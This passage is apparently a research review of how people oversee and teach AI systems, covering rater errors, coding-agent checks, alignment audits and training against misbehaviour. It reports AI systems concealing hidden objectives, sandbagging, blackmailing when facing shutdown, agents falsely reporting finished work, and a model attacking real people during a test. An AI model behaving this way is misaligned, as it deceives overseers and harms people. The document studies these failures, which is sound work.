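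This suggests that many raters will defend whatever they believe they chose, so asking for a written reason may not be much of a safeguard. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, and participants could no longer see the two answers side by side. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined consistency in two existing sets of ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

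Developers who rely on the usual measurements may not notice bad ratings. Wu trained reward models after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 points. Reversing half of them removes all the information, yet the resulting reward model still appeared to work. When Wu used it to pick the best of a growing number of answers, up to 64, the score it gave the chosen answer kept rising, but a reward model trained on clean labels scored the chosen answers no higher than random ones. Errors did the most damage in close calls, where real raters are also most likely to be unsure.

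### Whether experts do better

Hiring raters who call themselves experts does not guarantee more accurate judgments. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other online workers and 80.8% for local students of English. The recruitment website may not have made clear that "expertise" meant training in linguistics.

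Experts can also miss most errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. By that standard they missed 56% of the errors, which is within the range of Wen and colleagues' evaluators after training. Even when the experts recognised a problem, they often left their own rating of the video unchanged.

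For some outputs, experts don't agree on what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health, using the same instructions and scoring guide. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from .09 to .30, depending on what they were rating. Researchers usually want at least .40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are the most dangerous.

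Interviews indicated that the disagreement came mainly from different priorities rather than carelessness. One approach put safety first, another gave priority to keeping the person engaged, and a third stressed the person's culture. Applied consistently, these approaches led to different ratings of the same response. Averaging such ratings would train the model towards a compromise that none of the three psychiatrists might endorse. Without an agreed list of bad responses, there is also no agreed false positive rate to measure. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession, but they show that qualified people with the same instructions can disagree this much. The three communication specialists in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) mostly agreed with one another, so the amount of disagreement varies by subject.

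*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, and that when they do, only the best human ratings improve them further.

### Help from AI critics

Developers have also given raters an AI assistant that looks for errors. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then asked other contractors to review the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed, but CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' results mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in their specialist knowledge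 and the difficulty of the bugs. More time alone would probably not have been enough for Wen and colleagues' evaluators either.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in data that raters had marked as "flawless" and that had already been used to train ChatGPT.

A critic trained on people's ratings could learn to write convincing but empty criticism. The hidden bugs helped guard against this, because contractors who rated a criticism knew about at least one real bug and could check whether the critic had found it. CriticGPT still reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

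These are results from 2024, and later work has looked more closely at what kind of help is useful. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of their AI fact-checker's output on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. When raters saw its reasoning and its verdict, they were right about 85% of the time if the AI was right, compared with 71% without help, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters if the AI was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages was the one form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly:

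| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who saw the quotations still had to reach their own verdict, and a quotation can help them even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of these raters for the low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

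The benefit had disappeared when Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters again. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant once and then leaves it in place could therefore end up with less accurate ratings than with no assistant.

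Another way to keep raters from simply accepting one side is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a discussion with a single AI adviser. Jain and colleagues, however, found that opposing arguments neither helped raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. They suspect that raters may have ignored the arguments.

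*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies, in which evaluators knew that the model was usually but not always right. In one, simple forms of help gave no overall advantage, but arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong, much as they reduced false approval in Palod and colleagues' experiment. In the other, people researched the question online and became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. A reanalysis of earlier, more encouraging results found that they probably depended partly on evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

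Replacing the human judges with AI ones may not avoid these problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any open-source model that acted as judge. In debates within a single topic, AI judges that started out mostly right improved from 91% to 93%, while those that started out mostly wrong fell from 13% to 8%.

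## People who instruct language models and coding agents

People now most often teach a machine by writing instructions. They tell a language model what they want, or ask a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself) to build it. The person who wrote the instructions usually also judges whether the result is what they meant.

A request normally leaves the model unchanged, so the person has to explain the next task afresh. Most of the evidence therefore concerns how well people judge the output of a single task rather than lasting learning. Prompts that a developer writes once and applies to thousands of inputs come closer to teaching. Such a prompt has to work on cases its author hasn't seen, so judging it is much like judging a classifier.

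In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people who are not AI experts write prompts. Participants tended to generalise from single successes or failures, and one bad answer could lead them to throw out a prompt that was good overall. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) note in *Who Validates the Validators?* that participants did this even though the software supported systematic testing.

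One answer is weak evidence of how well a prompt works. Suppose one prompt gives good answers to 70% of inputs and another to 40%. Someone who tries each prompt once, on inputs picked at random, will see the better one do better only 42% of the time. The worse one will do better 12% of the time, and the rest will be ties. With ten tries each, the better prompt will give more good answers 88% of the time.

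### A defect that passes the checks

More tries don't help if none of them can reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote one function for each task. The function was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the required checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks despite a "silent" defect that the researchers had planted.

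Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

One function had to work out the total that each member owed, by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them too. Here are two tests of it, with invented amounts:

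| Test | Right total | Defective program's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved charge, $20 cancelled charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved charge, $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The test with the cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but the program will pass it whether it follows the intended rule or the proxy "add up the approved charges and ignore everything else". A hundred more tests without a refund wouldn't distinguish the two rules either. The test with the refund would, provided the person notices that the total should be zero.

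Dissanayake and colleagues measured three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* was how confident participants were that the finished program met every requirement and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each rated from 1 to 5. *Behavioural oversight* was what they did to check it, such as reading the code or running tests. *Effective oversight* was whether they removed the silent defect.

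### Confidence stayed flat

Participants removed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks, but average confidence hardly did:

| What the program does | Silent defect | Defects removed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Lists who attended each class | Drops members from their other classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
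| Reports each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Builds a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Totals members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People did best on the charges and were most confident about them. They did second best on the tags but were least confident about those. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 programs that still had a silent defect.

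Assuming participants repaired every obvious failure and left the correct programs intact, about 80% of their finished programs were right, so high confidence was not unreasonable over the session as a whole. But they were almost as confident about programs that still had a silent defect as about programs whose silent defect they had removed. Average confidence was 4.12 for the former and 4.30 for the latter in the first half of the session, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second half.

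People may need to notice a flaw before they become less confident in their judgment of an AI's output. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs "perfect". Students' confidence in their evaluations was about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale when they noticed minor flaws. Nobody measured how many of the "perfect" outputs were actually perfect, but students would have had no reason to be less confident because of flaws they missed.

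Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants removed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they removed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have been spent repairing it.

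### Checks that could not have failed

Most people who missed a defect had not been idle. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task required. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
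| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Found the defect through a relevant check and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. When a relevant check did produce such evidence, participants recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right check rather than understanding its result. These categories depend on the researchers' judgement, and two people who separately coded part of the data agreed 75% of the time.

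Some participants relied on the agent to check its own work. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases. Another asked it to write tests and then ran them. An agent that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests, and the code will pass them. A third participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, so they tested that themselves and saw the program fail.

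The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment also relied on simple tests that wrong programs could pass, just as people who train classifiers tend to test them on easy photographs. Here, though, the agent had not been trained to get past its reviewers, and a single planted mistake was enough to mislead them.

### Experience and practice

Better programmers removed more silent defects. The six beginners removed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who often delegates to an agent may get very good at delegating without getting better at checking the agent's work.

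Programming experience doesn't always help. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by language models. An assertion is a short line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident either way, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict accuracy. These results may differ from those of *Looks Fine to Me* because these programmers were judging a line of logic, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could run the program and watch what it did.

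Explanations didn't help the programmers either. When comments were vague and left out part of what an assertion required, the programmers were less accurate than with exact comments and more confident than with no comment.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants improved during the session. They removed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but a larger share of their checks produced evidence of the defect (57%, up from 42%), and they were better at recognising it. Their average confidence barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). Every participant saw their results, so the improvement could also have come from practice rather than this feedback. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which people may not do in ordinary work.

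An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants removed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so a larger study is needed to confirm the difference.

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, as the range from 8% to 75% shows. The tasks were also short and had no consequences. One participant said the tasks felt "low stakes" and that they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

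### When the agent reports success

People who can't or don't read an agent's work often rely on its own account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of an agent that uses a web browser. One person ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log showed three items in the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket held only two. In another task, people and agent together miscalculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12 attempts.

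Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but an agent can do that and still get a price wrong or miss a page. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

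False reports of success are common in real use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed logs of 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's actions. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by describing a feature as finished when it still failed. In 38% it had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted (an episode could have more than one label). The episodes include only problems that developers noticed, so we can't tell from the logs how many they missed.

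### What the request leaves out

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants had a full written description to check the program against. Real requests are often incomplete. Tang and colleagues found that 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread a developer's intention involved a request with an important gap. For instance, a developer who asked for "pagination" wanted links from page to page and got a page that scrolled forever.

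Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, removed some requirements from the descriptions of 49 programming problems and kept them as hidden tests. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, passed more than 92% of the tests for the stated requirements, but violated the unstated ones in 54.5% and 63.5% of problems, respectively. A program can therefore pass nearly every test of what a person wrote and still not do what the person meant. These percentages don't show how often models misread ordinary requests, which may leave out fewer requirements.

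Software can help by finding test inputs that expose ambiguity in a request. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs for one request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user a possible result and asks whether it is right. Suppose the request is to find the elements that two lists share. The lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3] on any reading, but [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 3] could give [1] or [1, 1], depending on whether repeats count. The user's answer shows which reading they intended.

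Repeated elements in a list are easy to overlook. One of the incorrect assertions that Kaufman and colleagues showed programmers described a program that finds shared elements. The assertion failed only when a list contained a repeated element, and just 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised that it was wrong.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. TiCoder also reduced mental effort and had no clear effect on the time they took. This fits the results of *Looks Fine to Me*, where people usually recognised a defect once they had the evidence but often failed to produce that evidence. However, TiCoder cannot expose a misreading that all the candidate programs share, because their outputs will match on every input and there will be no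 difference for the user to resolve.

### Intentions that change

In the cases so far, the person knew what they wanted, even if the request didn't fully express it. Shankar and colleagues found that people may still be working out what they want while they judge the results. They asked nine people who build products with language models to develop automatic checks for a prompt that told a model to extract up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each one. Participants chose criteria for a good answer and graded a sample of answers as good or bad.

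Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants began by rejecting any answer in which some of the extracted names weren't proper nouns, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most were. Another had ruled out hashtags, then saw the model turn "#Nike" into "Nike" and wasn't sure whether that still counted as a hashtag. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. One person twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

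Accuracy is harder to define when people change their minds about what they want. Suppose that all the names are proper nouns in 60 of 100 answers, most are in 25, and fewer are in the other 15. A developer estimates that 65% of the answers are good. If good means "all proper nouns", the estimate is 5 points too high. An hour later the developer decides that "most" is enough, and the same estimate is now 20 points too low, although the model has not changed. Researchers who measure accuracy should therefore state when the person made the judgement and which version of the goal they compared it with.

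It isn't obvious whether to score the model against the developer's earlier criterion or the later one. If the developer always wanted "most" but hadn't put it into words, the later criterion is better. If the developer relaxed the criterion because the model couldn't meet it, scoring against the later one would hide a failure. Shankar and colleagues' observations don't show which explanation is right, and both seem likely. The music students who changed their gestures to suit their classifiers similarly adapted their goal to the learner, and they were very satisfied with the result.

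Participants had at most 40 minutes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because they depended on the answers people saw, and new answers would keep arriving.

Standards can also rise over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, counting only models that had not changed. Voters compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and can say that both are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, partly because newer voters were harsher and partly because existing voters became harsher. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model won the same share of the contests that had a winner, so voters had not changed their minds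 about which model was better. The voters wrote their own questions, though, and these may have become harder in ways the study's controls for topic and difficulty didn't capture.

People sometimes change their ratings without changing their standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings were so unstable that one person's score would have to move by 4.4 points out of 10 to count as a real change of opinion. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people re-rated 71 conversations with an AI after about two days and trusted the answers slightly less. Trust was the only one of several ratings to change significantly, and it barely reached significance, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

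Changes in people's rating standards can make a system seem to improve when it hasn't. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to match researchers' first ratings, then used it to select new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once the team accounted for how much each person's rating of a repeated idea had changed.

A teacher can use the same method by regrading some old outputs alongside the new ones. If the old outputs get lower grades than before, the teacher's standard has probably risen. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on Chatbot Arena. They used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that from each model's results. The adjustment reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

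## Experts looking for an unintended goal in a trained model

When the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a hidden defect, it was usually because they hadn't thought of a check that would expose it. But they had a full description of what the program should do. Nobody has such a description for a language model that answers questions on almost any subject, so it is even harder to find out whether the model has learned a goal its developers didn't intend. Specialists call this work alignment auditing.

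Expertise alone doesn't guarantee success. The expert raters missed planted errors, and the roboticists could not teach the Nao to sweep by moving its arms. But auditors may have access to the model's inner workings and training data, which most teachers lack.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model with an unintended goal and asked other researchers to find it. The goal concerned the mistakes that reward models make when they stand in for human raters. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

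They first trained a language model on made-up documents that described these mistakes as research findings, so that it would learn which responses reward models score highly. Then they trained it to exploit some of the mistakes but not others. They also trained it not to reveal this when asked.

The model exploited mistakes that it had only read about, as well as those it had been rewarded for exploiting. If it had learned only separate habits, it would have shown just the rewarded ones. Testing it on the unrewarded mistakes, like moving the coin in CoinRun, separated two explanations that fit the training equally well. The result pointed to a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

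Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. They did not know its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a paying customer might, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, which contained the documents about reward models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that researchers can try to label. They also got the model to talk out of character, for example by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AuditBench* that writing as the user may bring out knowledge that a model has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant.

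Access probably helped a great deal, but only one of the four teams went without it, so the result doesn't establish that access made the difference. If one team had been bound to fail for some unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

### Why three out of four is not a detection rate

All four teams audited the same model, and three found its unintended objective. With so few attempts, this gives only a rough estimate of how often teams would find that objective, with a 95% interval of 19% to 99%. One model is also too small a sample to estimate how many models with unintended goals an audit would catch.

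The teams also knew that the model had an unintended goal. A team that found nothing on the first day had good reason to keep looking, and someone could tell it at the end whether it was right. After ordinary training, nobody knows whether the model has an unintended goal, so auditors who find nothing can't tell whether they missed one or there was none to find. They can also conclude that a model has an unintended goal when it doesn't, an error the teams couldn't make because the only model in the game had one.

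Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, of which 100 have an unintended goal. They find 75% of these goals, but also report one in 20% of the models that have none:

| | Unintended goal | No unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors report a goal | 75 | 180 |
| Auditors report nothing | 25 | 720 |

Only 29% of the reported goals are real. A report that finds no unintended goal is more useful, because it lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 3%. Both figures depend on how common unintended goals are and how often auditors raise false alarms. The game couldn't measure either, because it used only one model, which had an unintended goal.

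*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models as well as sandbaggers, which hide an ability during tests. The auditors had to decide whether each model was underperforming, not what its goal was. One team prepared two sandbaggers and three models that performed honestly but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, to distract the auditors. The auditors, a second team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

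The experts classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. This helped them find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have gotten by calling every model a sandbagger.

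The auditors faced an opponent who was trying to fool them. Taylor and colleagues think this fairly represents a dishonest developer, but that accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. They also warn that ten models (counting five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even so, the false accusations are a serious problem for anyone relying on an audit, because odd behaviour is common in language models and most of it is unrelated to a hidden aim.

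### The same auditor on different models

Human audits are slow and expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

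The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. However, success rates differed greatly between models. The models had learned their behaviour either from documents that described it or from conversations that demonstrated it, and each was then trained not to confess in one of two ways.

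| Models audited with the best tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned from documents, milder training against confessing | 86.6% |
| Learned from documents, stronger training against confessing | 82.6% |
| Learned from demonstrations (average of both types) | about 31% |

The last figure is calculated from the published averages, assuming equal numbers of each kind of model. The auditor, the tool and the list of hidden behaviours were the same throughout, so a developer who quoted one success rate would also have to say how the behaviour got into the model. The developer doesn't know this when an unintended goal comes from ordinary training.

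Marks and colleagues' model had learned about its objective from documents too, which may have made it one of the easier cases, although it also had other training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the more general point that nobody knows whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

More evidence doesn't always help an auditor either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful clues when tested on their own but did not improve the agent's audits. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't tell the clue from the noise, and sometimes it had the clue but still didn't guess correctly. One tool, which adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. These results are for one fairly small AI agent, though, and human auditors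 might benefit more from the same tools.

### When the test becomes a lesson

Besides auditing models, developers build tests for particular kinds of bad behaviour and train the model until it passes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this misled the researchers, or could have if they hadn't also looked beyond those tests.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model facing shutdown can blackmail the person responsible. In another, it can sabotage a competitor's research, and in a third, it can frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across the three.

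Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on similar dilemmas. They generated tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the bad option. Training on these reduced the rate of bad choices only to 15%. They then had the model write its responses under extra instructions to consider its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often discussed why the bad option was wrong, and training on them worked much better.

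In another set of training conversations, the user, rather than the model, faced a dilemma. They could get something reasonable by breaking the rules or evading supervision, and the model gave a thoughtful answer when they asked for advice.

| Further training | Amount (million tokens) | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | 30 | 15% |
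| Dilemmas like the test, with better reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, but more of them | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |

The last two models looked equally good on this test but differed on a broader automated audit of situations unlike it. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared.

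People made the same mistake when they tested a classifier with photographs like the ones they had trained it on. Here, the training also removed a useful warning. Before it, the dilemmas were a sample of situations the model hadn't been prepared for, so the 22% result suggested there would be problems in other such situations too. The training removed that warning but left most of the problem in place. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, though they think it is sensible for a narrow problem such as one specific way of tricking a model.

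A released model shows the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test and hardly ever chose blackmail. But in situations very unlike those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### What carried over better

The advice may have worked because it was so different from the test. A model that learns to avoid blackmail in stories about blackmail could be following one of many narrow rules. A model that gives good advice about a copyright dispute and also behaves well when threatened with shutdown needs something that applies to both.

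The quality of the answers mattered too. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the trained model still took the bad option 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. The dilemmas didn't go through this step, so some of the advantage of the advice may come from better answers rather than the change of subject. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

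Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, they took ordinary training conversations with harmful requests, varied the instructions preceding them, and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. The model then improved faster on the dilemmas. The effect was small, but it resembled the benefit of moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels.

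These results all come from automated tests run by the company that trained the models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the broader audit also covers a limited set of situations, and that even a score of zero on the dilemmas doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher, gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods whose effects carried over to the tests they had, while Lindsey was describing what often happens, to explain his team's choice of research. Together they suggest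 that a developer shouldn't assume a lesson has carried over until somebody has tested it in situations very different from the training.

### Asking the model what is right

A simpler way to find out what a model has learned is to ask it. If it can explain that an action is wrong, a teacher may well conclude that it won't take that action.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The people had nothing to do with the test. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it would have stopped if it had understood that the targets were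 real.

They replayed the incident in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all indicating that the person affected was real and not part of the exercise. At each stage, they let the model carry on with its task and, separately, asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was permitted.

With about four additions, the model said more than half the time that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still went ahead in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

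The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the person was real, only three models showed a clear gap. The replays were also simulations, and models may act differently in scenarios they identify as possible simulations. The seventh model never attacked, possibly in part because it more often identified the scenario as a possible test of its alignment, so its good behaviour is also hard to interpret.

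Still, a teacher who had interviewed Mythos 5 would have heard the right answer and wrongly concluded that the model had learned what was intended. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues give a similar explanation for the blackmail by Claude 4. At the time, almost all the training meant to make the model behave well consisted of ordinary conversations in which it had no tools.

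Questioning a model after the event also has problems. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model that falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The paper compares several ways of detecting such behaviour on five sets of tests, including tests for flattery, lying under pressure and cheating at programming. It scores each method on discrimination, as Steyvers and colleagues did, but here that means how well the method separates real misbehaviour from innocent cases.

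| Source of the judgement | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about its own actions | 77.6% |
| A more capable model that reads the conversation | 82.8% |
| The model, after general training in honesty | 86.4% |
| A separate "observer" role within the same model | 90.7% |

The observer is the same network answering in a different role, and its training rewards it only for describing the assistant's behaviour accurately. Larger outside models trained on the same questions and answers scored below 70%, so the observer apparently benefits from sharing the assistant's internal activity. The direct question scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. But it gives the person asking a single answer rather than a finely graded score, and they have no easy way to tell an honest answer from a repeated falsehood.

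### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should give a person more information than a yes or no. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (July 2025), Chan, Yong and Bach tested whether people could predict from this reasoning if the model's answer to a harmful request would be safe. An answer was safe if the model refused or gave no useful help, and unsafe if it complied.

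Seven computer science graduate students who worked with language models took part. Chan and colleagues split them into two groups, presumably of three and four. One group could study 100 examples of reasoning labelled with what the model did next, while the other got only the instructions. Everyone then made predictions for the same 60 cases.

| | With labelled examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
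| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| F1 score for safe answers | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Agreement within the group (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The difference in accuracy is about one case in 60, so the examples probably did no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Accuracy of 76% or 78% is also less impressive than it sounds, because three quarters of the answers in some of the study's data were unsafe, and a person who always predicted "unsafe" there would have been right 75% of the time.

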